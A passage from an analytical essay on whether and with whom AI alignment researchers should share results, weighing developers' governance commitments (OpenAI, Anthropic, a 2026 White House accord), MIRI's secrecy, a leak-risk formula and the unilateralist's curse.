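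A recipient can be committed to helping people now without being committed to the long-term future, or the reverse. A company might sell useful medicines cheaply and have no view about the next thousand years, while its founder might want humanity to settle other star systems and consider harm to people along the way a minor concern. For most results, the holder of the research should worry more about the founder.

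The command scale covers beliefs as well as aims. Yudkowsky's example of the bottom of the scale is Larry Page, a founder of Google. In his account, Page rightly wanted to treat digital minds well, but also expected AGI to be friendly automatically and might have objected to alignment as a way to keep it "chained up". The people in command also decide whether anyone else's good intentions affect what the organisation does. If a new owner can overrule a conscientious research team, the holder has to assess the owner.

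Yudkowsky thought a commitment to the common good was easier to achieve than the other dimensions, but he warned that neither a mission statement about moral humility nor a fragile balance between humble leaders and others was enough. Whoever holds the research therefore needs some way to check that a recipient's commitment is dependable and not merely stated.

### Four tests of a promise

"We want AI to benefit everyone" is a promise that nobody could prove a company had broken. Compare an invented alternative, in which a company promises a fifth of its profits above $10 billion a year to an independent fund. An auditor publishes the payment, and only a court can release the company from the agreement. This promise is more credible because it is:

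- specific, so people who disagree about the company can still agree on whether it paid;
- costly to keep, since the company has to give up money it would like to have;
- hard for its authors to revoke, because they need the consent of somebody who doesn't share their interest;
- checkable by outsiders, who don't have to take the company's word for the payment.

These tests measure how far a holder can rely on a promise. A cynical company may pass them by promising something unimportant, so the holder must also ask whether the promise covers the harm it fears. A company may also fail the tests despite being sincere, because it has never written its intentions down.

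### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The promise is more specific than most, although OpenAI decides which rivals are value-aligned and may choose another trigger. Keeping it would be extremely costly. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of critics, values the OpenAI nonprofit's 26 percent stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company.

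Competition law could also make a promise to stop competing harder to keep. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case in which four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI down. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. A promise to stop competing could raise similar objections, which would give a reluctant company a respectable reason to break it.

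The Charter does worse on revocation. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware treated the Charter as important. But the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) states that the new company "will publish" the Charter, which describes the principles it will use. That is a weaker duty than having to follow the Charter. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to certain changes, such as a sale or a new mission, but changes to the Charter are not on that list. Not For Private Gain calls the Charter requirement an important concession, but adds that the promise to stop and assist doesn't legally bind the company because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document.

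Outsiders can read the Charter but can't tell whether the condition has been met. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose how it would put the promise into practice. A holder can ask OpenAI which projects it currently considers value-aligned, and how likely it thinks each is to build AGI within two years. If nobody there has an answer, the promise probably isn't affecting the company's decisions.

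In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that leave the promise out. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is compatible with the Charter, but a company can collaborate with a rival while still competing with it. Altman also wrote that OpenAI would be transparent about when and why its principles changed, but he did not mention the Charter or explain how the two documents fit together. In a policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the new principles. The Charter was still on its website later that month.

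### What OpenAI's restructuring changed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, with caps on investors' profits. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, Microsoft could earn at most 100 times its initial investment, or $100 billion on $1 billion. Profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The caps would reduce investors' returns only if AI became extremely profitable, which is when the public would most want a share.

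Investors then pressed for a different arrangement. In late 2024 they invested $6.6 billion, which would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary for-profit business. That December, OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would run charitable projects and have only a minority shareholder's control over the company.

In 2025, OpenAI argued that restructuring would let it raise the capital its mission required, and that the nonprofit's resources would grow with the company. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) described the plan as part of nearly a decade of continuous evolution in pursuit of its mission. By then it had agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. The two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions before they allowed the deal. Not For Private Gain compares the resulting compromise with the old structure.

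| Commitment | 2019 to 2025 | Since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mission comes before profit | For all decisions | For safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit control | Control of management | Appoints the company's directors and must approve safety and security decisions |
| Who governs AGI once it exists | The nonprofit | The nonprofit has no special right |
| Very large profits | The nonprofit receives everything above the caps | No caps; the nonprofit has 26 percent of the shares and a right to more if their value rises tenfold within 15 years |

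The new company is a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider society's interests as well as its shareholders'. This form alone guarantees little, because the board decides how to weigh those interests. The California Attorney General's terms add that on safety and security, the board must "consider only the Mission", and that a committee of the nonprofit can order precautions "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year. Neither side can end the agreement alone. Delaware's attorney general will also get advance notice of significant corporate governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

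These terms are much harder to revoke than the Charter, and a power to stop a release is specific. But that power doesn't help when an unreleased model does the harm, as happened with Hugging Face. In such cases, the public depends on the committee's broader duty to oversee development. Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025 that a document defining the committee's powers was not public.

The nonprofit's control also depends on people who serve on both its board and the company's. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from a year after the agreement, they make up nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second independent member. The critics suspect that OpenAI appointed him for good publicity during an uproar over safety. Even so, he has the expertise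 that Not For Private Gain had asked for, and a holder could reasonably count his appointment in OpenAI's favour.

Money may influence the directors too. Not For Private Gain warns that the right to extra shares rewards the nonprofit for favouring speed. Other shareholders can also dismiss company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in a year. While the nonprofit holds 26 percent, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to vote for a dismissal. The threat is therefore small for now, but it will grow if the nonprofit's share shrinks.

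Legal control can differ from practical control. In November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit still had full authority, its board dismissed Sam Altman but had to take him back within a week, after most employees threatened to leave. A research holder that relies on a board's power to stop something should ask what would happen if staff and investors objected.

Critics have made much of a smaller change, the removal of the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement, which had described AI that "safely benefits humanity". The Conversation found that the word was missing from the company's tax filing for 2024. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter did not contain the word either. A holder can learn more from the loss of the profit caps, which were specific and potentially costly, and which OpenAI gave up when it wanted more capital.

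Some later decisions point the other way. *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI ruled out a stock-market listing that year because of safety concerns. By delaying, OpenAI risked helping Anthropic, which was reportedly planning its own listing. But outsiders can't easily tell how much safety influenced the decision, and postponing a listing doesn't commit OpenAI to anything afterwards.

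### Anthropic's trust and its pledge to pause

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has a trust where OpenAI has a foundation. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic said that trustees with no financial stake in the company would gain the power to elect a majority of its board. This avoids having the same people on both sides. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. A holder should ask how large that majority must be and who owns the shares.

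Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will adopt as its models become more capable. The policy once included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready, but version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published plans for safety work and reports on risk.

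There is a serious argument for the change. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones reach dangerous capabilities first, and the careful company can no longer study the strongest systems or influence how others use them. But almost any developer in a close race could use the same argument to avoid pausing, and that is when a pledge to pause would be most useful. The new condition is also harder to check, since Anthropic's estimate of its lead depends on what it believes about its rivals' unpublished models.

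The pledge was specific and would have required a large sacrifice, but Anthropic had written it and could change it. Even after the policy changed, the company halted some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, so it may still be willing to pause. A holder learns more from this pause than from the policy's wording, although halting some training environments for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than a general halt.

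### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed in September 2026 is about one page long. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its central promise, "robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models". The signatories say they are committed to this whether or not the law requires it.

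These are identifiable duties, and an outsider could find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is harder to tell whether the auditor's work is any good. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The accord also creates no legal duty, so a company could abandon it at any time and suffer little beyond embarrassment. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the approach as corporate self-policing. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

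For a holder interested in the common good, what the accord covers matters more than whether it is legally binding. The companies promise that their technology will behave "as intended", but they don't say whose intentions those should be. A company could keep every part of the accord and still use its AI only to enrich its owners, so compliance is almost no evidence of good aims, though it is some evidence of competence.

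### What outside ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the best-known comparison of developers. For its 2025 editions, the institute collected public documents and companies' survey answers. A panel of outside experts gave the companies letter grades in six domains, including governance and accountability, safety frameworks, and information sharing.

None of the index's six domains directly measures whom a company intends its AI to benefit. Governance is the closest, because it covers the structures that might hold a company to its purpose, but a company with good structures can still have narrow aims. The index also rewards disclosure, which helped put Anthropic first in the summer 2026 edition. Disclosure lets a holder check a company's promises, but rewarding it may make a secretive company look worse than it is. A holder should read the governance grade and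 the reasons for it separately from the overall score.

*OpenAI Report Card* addresses the question more directly, since it grades OpenAI on its duties under the law and the 2025 agreement. It lists business dealings between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders hold stakes, and criticises the closure of four safety teams over about two years. However, opponents of the restructuring wrote it, and because it covers only OpenAI, a holder can't use it to compare recipients. It is most useful as a list of claims to put to OpenAI.

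### Whose conception of the good?

All these checks assume the holder knows what the common good is. Yudkowsky's adequate level requires a commitment to something like coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal for what a very powerful AI should eventually aim at. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act where those wishes agree.

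Suppose a man wants a medicine because he wrongly believes it will cure him. If he knew more, he would want a different one, so the AI would act on his wish to get well. Nearly everyone would presumably still want children not to die of malaria if they knew more, and the AI could act on that. If people still disagreed about how to worship, it would leave that to them. This approach is attractive because the developers don't have to impose their present opinions on everyone else forever.

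Many people who care about the common good would still refuse. A religious believer may hold that what is right doesn't depend on what anybody would want, however well informed. A democrat may say that authority comes from people's actual consent, and that whoever designs the extrapolation has great power over its result. Other critics doubt that people's idealised wishes would overlap much, or object that animals have interests too. Even Yudkowsky's improving level includes some of this disputed philosophy. He wanted leaders who would not oppose gradual steps towards a "postbiological future", but someone may want people to flourish and also to remain biological.

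Yudkowsky answered the democratic objection by imagining that people on Earth vote that emulations (digital copies of human minds) are not real people. If nearly all future minds were digital, that vote could leave 99.9 percent of all minds without civil rights. He thought an appeal to democracy defeats itself if it leaves almost everyone unable to vote. This is a real problem for majority rule, but it doesn't show that extrapolation would give the right answer or that any developer could carry it out.

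A holder that required the whole adequate level of commitment to the common good would mostly be selecting recipients that share one philosophy. It would also be relying on a promise about the distant future that nobody can check. The short-term half of the level is easier to accept. Under it, a recipient's leaders "would not do everything that seems to them like a good idea", and would first make sure they were not the ones to wreck humanity. A believer, a democrat and a transhumanist could all ask that of a recipient.

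### Thinner standards

A holder can also choose a standard that does not specify what the ultimate good is. The instruments above contain versions of three such standards, and each would admit some recipients that another would exclude.

| Standard | Who could meet it | Who would fail it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad distribution of benefits | A company that sells useful AI cheaply to everyone, perhaps including one that releases dangerous models too freely | A company that keeps its best systems for its owners; a military project that shares nothing |
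| Accountability to law | Any developer that obeys courts and regulators, even in a country whose laws require it to spy on dissidents | A developer that hides incidents from regulators or moves abroad to escape them |
| Refusal to help anyone seize power | Developers with very different moral and commercial aims | A company that would help its founder or government escape elections; perhaps also a project that seeks a permanent veto over its rivals |

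Broad distribution conflicts most directly with Yudkowsky's view. Altman wrote that OpenAI's goal is to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", so that a few companies don't hold all the power. On Yudkowsky's command scale, a leader who wants an AGI in every household doesn't reach even the token level. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an earlier essay in which Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist compared AI with cars, which society made safer with better roads and seat-belt laws without stopping people from driving. The comparison is reasonable for harms that are limited and frequent enough to learn from, but it fails if a single misuse could kill millions. A holder could avoid part of the conflict by asking the recipient to share the benefits, such as medicines or income, without requiring it to give everybody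 the most dangerous systems.

One advantage of accountability to law is that somebody else enforces it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both OpenAI's nonprofit and the company as defendants and relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The attorney general wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from practices he considers risky, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The state sued four months after the attack. Courts can deter a company and compensate its victims, but they can't reverse a catastrophe, and a recipient's obedience to the law offers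 little reassurance to a holder who fears the government that makes it.

A standard of refusing to help anyone seize power covers the worst things a bad principal could do, and people who disagree about almost everything else can support it. OpenAI promised in its Charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but "unduly" is open to interpretation. Yudkowsky's plan is a hard case. He wanted a careful project to use its AGI to stop others from building a dangerous one. He considered this a necessary precaution, but outsiders might see it as a seizure of power. A holder that adopts this standard has to decide beforehand whether it would accept such a project and who would have to authorise it.

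Guest and colleagues suggest a simpler filter for some findings that could also raise capabilities, which is to consider sharing them only with groups that work on reducing AI risks. This avoids questions about a recipient's ultimate values, but it is hard to apply to a large developer whose safety team works alongside its product team.

Whichever standard the holder chooses, it can apply that standard by asking about the recipient's conduct. For a training method that makes AI more obedient, for example, the holder could ask the recipient to name a profitable contract it has refused because of how the customer would use the system. The holder could then ask who would have the power to refuse if the order came from the recipient's chief executive, or if the customer were its own government.

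## Weighing sharing against withholding

The holder of an alignment result may check a potential recipient for months and still be unsure whether to trust it. Suppose the holder is 80 percent confident that the recipient is competent and 80 percent confident that its aims are good. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is only 64 percent. Whether that is high enough to justify sharing depends on how much good or harm the result could do, how likely it is to leak, and what the holder would lose by withholding it.

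### What withholding costs

When MIRI adopted its secrecy policy in 2018, Soares expected substantial costs and listed five:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, because it would have fewer chances to try working with people.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without its insights.
- Visitors and outside scientists could give it less feedback.
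- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and have social costs.

MIRI planned to work hard on recruitment. Soares wasn't very worried about slowing others down, since few of them had shown much interest in MIRI's unfinished ideas, but he thought MIRI would probably face the policy's other drawbacks in full. Those drawbacks were why it hadn't adopted the policy years earlier. He still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's own research significantly.

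The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that AI researchers prefer employers that let them publish, partly because papers show future employers what they can do. The most capable young researchers have the most to gain from publishing, so a secretive organisation may lose the people it most wants to hire.

Withholding research also disadvantages some people who never deal with the organisation holding it. In the discussion under Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), someone planning a dissertation on how to limit the impact of AI systems said it would be frustrating to duplicate what MIRI already knew. Another commenter was concerned about people who might join the field in five years, because reading existing work early would let them arrive having already thought along the right lines for years. A third thought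 MIRI's policy of withholding research was very bad for building a field but sensible for an organisation that cared only about its own research progress.

Duplicated work isn't always wasted. One commenter described a NASA practice in which three teams write the same software independently and the spacecraft follows the majority when the programs disagree. Separate alignment teams might likewise catch each other's mistakes, but they would eventually have to share their work to compare it.

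Sharing research with a single recipient brings only some of the benefits of publishing it. The recipient gives feedback and makes faster progress, but students and most donors still don't see the work.

### What MIRI's closed research produced

According to MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), the research MIRI had described in 2018 had made less concrete progress than it expected, and it was scaling the work back. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about, which sought foundations for AI that didn't rely on gradient descent, had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others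 moved on to different experiments.

Secrecy did not cut off MIRI's funding. MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020 and decided not to hold a formal fundraiser that winter. More than two-thirds of the money came from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, so a secretive organisation without such a funder might raise less.

MIRI also continued to publish some work. In 2020 this included Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis under consideration. But most of MIRI's research remained undisclosed, and it warned that its public work was not representative of the rest.

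In 2023, within five years of deciding to leave outreach to others, MIRI began to put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had become more pessimistic that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and politicians and the public were more receptive to its warnings than it had expected.

The evidence doesn't show that secrecy ruined the research. Soares considered three explanations, and secrecy wasn't one of them. Outside critics might have noticed a flaw in the theory sooner, or they might have misunderstood the work, as Soares said readers of MIRI's earlier papers often had. Nobody ran the same project in the open for comparison, and MIRI's published research hasn't solved alignment either.

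The case counts against Soares's forecast. He predicted a significant speed-up, but two years later he gave slow progress as one reason for losing hope. However, he meant slow relative to how soon AGI might arrive, and the work could have been even slower in public.

The case also doesn't show whether the policy prevented any harm. If MIRI's unpublished notes contain an idea that would have made AI more powerful, withholding them may have been wise even though the project failed, but outsiders can't check whether they do. Outsiders can't learn much from the failure either, because MIRI announced its general approach and its disappointment but not the details of what it tried, so another team could spend years on the same dead end.

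### A simple rule

A holder can compare the expected good and harm of sharing with a particular recipient. It needs five estimates:

- *q*, the chance that the recipient uses the result well;
- *B*, the benefit if it does;
- *C*, the harm if it doesn't;
- *L*, the chance that sharing causes the result to leak to others;
- *H*, the harm if it leaks.

All the benefits and harms are relative to what would happen if the holder kept the result. Sharing then gains *qB* on average, and loses (1 − *q*)*C* through the recipient's own misuse or mistakes and *LH* through leaks. The holder should share if

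*qB* > (1 − *q*)*C* + *LH*

Adding *qC* to both sides gives *q*(*B* + *C*) > *C* + *LH*, so the condition becomes

*q* > (*C* + *LH*) / (*B* + *C*)

The right-hand side is the lowest confidence in the recipient that would justify sharing. In an invented example, *B* = 4, *C* = 2 and *H* = 10, and a leak is worse than misuse by the recipient because it puts the result in many more hands. With no chance of a leak, the holder would need to be only 33 percent confident in the recipient.

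The chance of a leak, *L*, rises with the number of people who know. If each person keeps the secret with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* people all keep it with probability *pⁿ*, so *L* = 1 − *pⁿ*. Conjecture, an AI safety company, used this arithmetic to explain why it restricts information even among its own staff. With 30 people, the chance that everyone keeps the secret is 74 percent if each is 99 percent reliable, 21 percent at 95 percent, and 4 percent at 90 percent.

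| People told | Each is 99 percent reliable | Each is 95 percent reliable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | *L* = 0.05; share if *q* is above 0.42 | *L* = 0.23; share if *q* is above 0.71 |
| 10 | *L* = 0.10; share if *q* is above 0.49 | *L* = 0.40; never share |
| 30 | *L* = 0.26; share if *q* is above 0.77 | *L* = 0.79; never share |

"Never share" means that the required confidence is above 1. This happens when *LH* is greater than *B*, because the expected harm from leaks outweighs the benefit even if the holder is certain of the recipient. A holder with 64 percent confidence in a recipient should share with five very reliable people there, but not with 30, and not with five people who are each 95 percent reliable.

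Nobody can tell by talking to people whether they are 99 or 95 percent reliable, but several of these cases depend on the difference. An organisation can more easily control how many people it tells. Conjecture points out that a secret is also easier to keep for a month than for ten years. If each person has a 99 percent chance of keeping a result secret for a year, the chance that at least one of 30 people lets it out within five years is 78 percent.

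Assuming that people's failures are independent can make the estimated risk of a leak too low or too high. If all 30 people work from the same server, one break-in exposes the result however discreet they are, and telling fewer people doesn't help much. But if they all have the same good training, they may tend to fail together, which would make the chance that at least one fails lower than the formula implies.

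The holder should also count only the leaks that sharing adds. If 20 people in its own organisation already know the result and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 18 percent before the holder shares anything. Telling five more people raises the chance to 22 percent, so *L* is 0.04 rather than 0.05.

Some gains from sharing don't depend on how the recipient uses the result. For example, the recipient's engineers may find an error, or their interest may help the holder recruit. The holder can subtract the value of these gains, *W*, from the numerator. With *W* = 1 and five reliable people, the required confidence falls from 0.42 to 0.25. A holder that ignores the costs on MIRI's list will therefore withhold too much.

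The estimates are still guesses. With five reliable people and the other numbers unchanged, lowering *H* to 1 gives a threshold of 0.34, and raising it to 100 means never sharing. Two sensible people could easily disagree about *H* by that much. The calculation is most useful for finding out which disagreement matters, so that they don't argue about the recipient's character when they really disagree about what a leak would do.

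Full publication is the extreme case, where *L* is 1 and *H* is the net harm from everyone having the result. If publication would do more good than harm, as it would for something like interval arithmetic, *H* is negative and the holder has little reason to choose among recipients.

### Rediscovery and short timelines

The chance that someone else will find a result anyway makes the decision less important but doesn't by itself favour sharing, although people who want to release a result often use it as an argument. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that everybody would soon have the result regardless. Sharing then changes nothing half the time, so *B*, *C* and *H* all halve, to 2, 1 and 5. With five reliable people, the threshold is (1 + 0.049 × 5) / (2 + 1), which is still 0.42. The same reasoning applies to the claim that a result is too minor to matter.

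Rediscovery does favour sharing when it removes more of the harm than of the benefit. If it halves *C* and *H* but leaves *B* at 4, the threshold drops to 0.25. If it halves only *B*, the threshold rises to 0.62. So the holder has to ask who would find the result independently. Christiano's claim that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway relies on the first case. Some advocates of secrecy expect the second, because they think people who care about alignment are more likely to have had the important insights already, so publication mostly informs people who don't care.

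The history of nuclear weapons includes examples of rediscovery, but they don't all support the same conclusion about sharing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the process, which made an enormous explosion possible. He assumed correctly that other scientists were doing similar experiments. At first he resolved to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

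Governments kept the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb secret until the late 1970s, when only four of them are thought to have known it. Then Howard Morland worked it out and published it in the American magazine *The Progressive*. According to a commenter on Kosoy's *Needed* (2020), which calls for a shared policy on dangerous AI results, Morland relied mostly on public sources and got the most help from drawings in an encyclopedia. The US Department of Energy tried to stop publication, which convinced people that he was at least partly right.

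An organisation that asks for a result and gets a nervous refusal may learn that there is something to find. One commenter thought AI researchers had an advantage over weapons designers because their field is so large that an idea can sit unnoticed in a published paper. Backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust neural networks, came years after the earliest work on them. But the commenter had also stumbled on concepts they could have learned months earlier from the right three sentences by somebody else. An organisation that describes a secret result even in general terms may therefore reveal more than it intends.

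Short timelines change *H* and *B* by different amounts. As Soares conceded, if AGI is close, a new theory has little time to influence capabilities. Suppose this reduces *H* for a theoretical result from 10 to 2. Telling 30 reliable people would then require a confidence of 0.42 instead of 0.77. But the theory also has less time to help anyone make AI safe, so *B* should fall too. If *B* falls from 4 to 1, the threshold rises to 0.84.

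Short timelines don't offer the same reassurance about a training method, because a leak could still affect the systems that matter most and leave less time to repair the damage. The holder also doesn't know which timeline it is in. Soares thought short timelines plausible but wouldn't commit MIRI to a policy that was safe only if timelines were short. A holder can take the same precaution by averaging over the possibilities. If *H* is equally likely to be 2 or 10, it should use 6.

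### When several groups can release the same result

If independent rediscovery is common, several groups may be deciding whether to release the same result without knowing of each other. Bostrom and his co-authors show that these separate decisions make release too likely, even if every group cares only about the common good. They call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose five groups have a result that would do more harm than good if published. Each group has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the chance that at least one publishes it is

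1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ = 0.41

With one group, the chance would have been 10 percent. The result gets out even though no group is reckless or biased, because the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who has overestimated the value most, and so pays too much.

Selective sharing can create the same situation. If a holder gives its result to four other organisations, any of them can later publish it in good faith. The holder therefore needs to include deliberate release in its estimate of *L*, as well as theft and carelessness.

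Experienced bidders protect themselves by bidding less than they think the item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that groups do something similar by asking what they would believe if they knew they were the most optimistic. In one version of their model, the true value of an action varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so does the error in each group's estimate. A single group should act if its estimate is above zero. With two groups, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. Groups can do this without communicating, but they have to guess how many others there are.

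*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply to the paper, emphasises this point. It objects that people describe the curse as a flaw in collective action that affects any agent, when it affects only those who fail to allow for their position. That is correct in theory, but groups that discover something exciting may not think to discount their own enthusiasm, and Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubted that real people could carry out the full calculation.

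Consulting others is a more practical remedy. If the five groups voted and followed the majority, a harmful release would require at least three of them to be wrong, and the chance of that is under 1 percent. Where a vote is impossible, a group can try to predict the result. Collective restraint has precedents. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different sources until they could discuss the dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the work.

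However, the holder of a result may have to disclose it to advisers to ask whether it should be published. Suppose a holder has a 10 percent chance of wrongly publishing something that would do 10 units of harm, for an expected loss of 1. If it instead consults two independent advisers, each as good a judge as itself, and follows the majority of the three, the chance of a mistake falls to 2.8 percent. If each adviser is 99 percent likely to keep the secret, the expected loss, including leaks, is about 0.5, so asking them is worthwhile. If each is only 95 percent likely to keep it, the expected loss is about 1.2, and the holder does better to decide alone.

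A holder can reduce this risk by describing the type of result and leaving out the details, though the advice will then be less informed. It should also choose advisers who don't all think alike. Five researchers who learned about AI risk from the same few essays may all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence. A commenter on Kosoy's proposal noted that if people consult only within their own organisation, the least cautious organisation still decides whether to share, even though the least cautious person no longer does.

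The opposite of the curse occurs when any one group can block publication. Suppose that publishing a result would be good, that all five groups must agree, and that each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 41 percent. A holder that lets every adviser veto publication therefore lowers the risk of a mistaken release but raises the risk of a mistaken refusal. Majority decisions avoid both problems, which is a reason to prefer them unless a mistaken release would be much worse than a mistaken refusal.

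Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their advice. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that a bias towards acting alone was useful when scholars were too deferential to authority. Scientists now win prizes for being original and first, so they may need less encouragement to act alone.

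Ellsberg's example also seems a poor guide to alignment research because he exposed a government's actions, and the public could use that information to hold it to account, whereas a researcher who publishes a new training method gives people a tool. The comparison is closer when an alignment result is evidence that a company's system is dangerous, and acting alone is then easier to justify.

### Openness or silence

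So far the question has been whether to share one result with one recipient. Alignment researchers also disagree about whether the whole field should share or withhold results by default, and some reach nearly opposite conclusions.

Bostrom takes a middle position. He thinks openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals is plausibly good, but he worries more about openness about source code and scientific ideas, because it would leave rival developers more evenly matched. Suppose a developer has built a superintelligent AI and needs another six months to make it safe. With a year's lead, it can wait, but if ten others have the same algorithms, one of them may go ahead without safeguards. Such close competition would also make it hard for the leader to adopt a safety measure that made its AI run a hundred times more slowly.

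He sees some advantages in openness even here, since it makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. He suggests partial openness, so that outsiders can contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. This is attractive if safety techniques are easy to tell apart from general scientific ideas. They are hard to separate in a result with a lot of spillover, so his argument for sharing safety techniques conflicts with his argument for withholding scientific ideas.

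Those who favour near-total silence believe that hardly any research helps only with alignment. They argue that far more people, with more money, are trying to make AI powerful than to align it, and so will make more use of any published idea. They also think that aligning a superintelligence takes longer than building one, because more of the steps have to happen in sequence. Alignment has to be solved before superintelligence is built, so an idea that speeds up both may still do harm. They would therefore confine ideas about AI to private conversations between people who trust each other. They concede that this would make alignment harder to solve, and that no good system for private sharing exists.

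Supporters of openness answer by comparing the number of safety and capabilities researchers. Suppose there are more than ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, and both groups are equally able. If all the safety researchers switched to capabilities, they would speed up capabilities by less than 10 percent. If they instead stopped publishing, and this halved their productivity, safety research would slow down by 50 percent. On these numbers, withholding research would slow safety far more than sharing it would speed up capabilities.

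RLHF is the standard counterexample to estimating spillover by counting researchers, because a few safety researchers may have done more for AI products than a typical capabilities team. If safety researchers often make such discoveries, the count underestimates the spillover. But the size of RLHF's effect is disputed. The figure of 50 percent is also a guess, and MIRI expected secrecy to make its researchers faster.

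A commenter on Kosoy's proposal suggested an intermediate rule for the field. If alignment and capability are each a single quantity, and the outcome depends on which reaches some unknown threshold first, then researchers should publish a result only if it adds more alignment per unit of capability than future research will on average. For example, if future research will add 1 unit of alignment for every 20 of capability, a result that adds 1 for every 5 is worth publishing, even though it brings powerful AI closer, but a result that adds 1 for every 30 is not.

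Kosoy replied that the average has to include the holder's own future work. A group whose results are usually excellent should sometimes hold back one that is only slightly better than the rest of the world's, because publishing it uses up time in which the group could have produced something better. She added that if the world is on course to fail, a result that only speeds it along that course does harm, because it leaves less time for a lucky change of direction.

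The ratio doesn't account for the false reassurance a method could give. One researcher who generally supports sharing would be careful about sharing a method that gave an AI the right goals in training but did nothing to detect deception, because companies might mistake it for a complete solution. A critic replied that the holder can publish the method's flaws along with it, and that companies will probably build powerful AI whether or not they have a solution. The researcher doubted that a warning would help with readers who don't believe that the part of the problem the method leaves unsolved is real.

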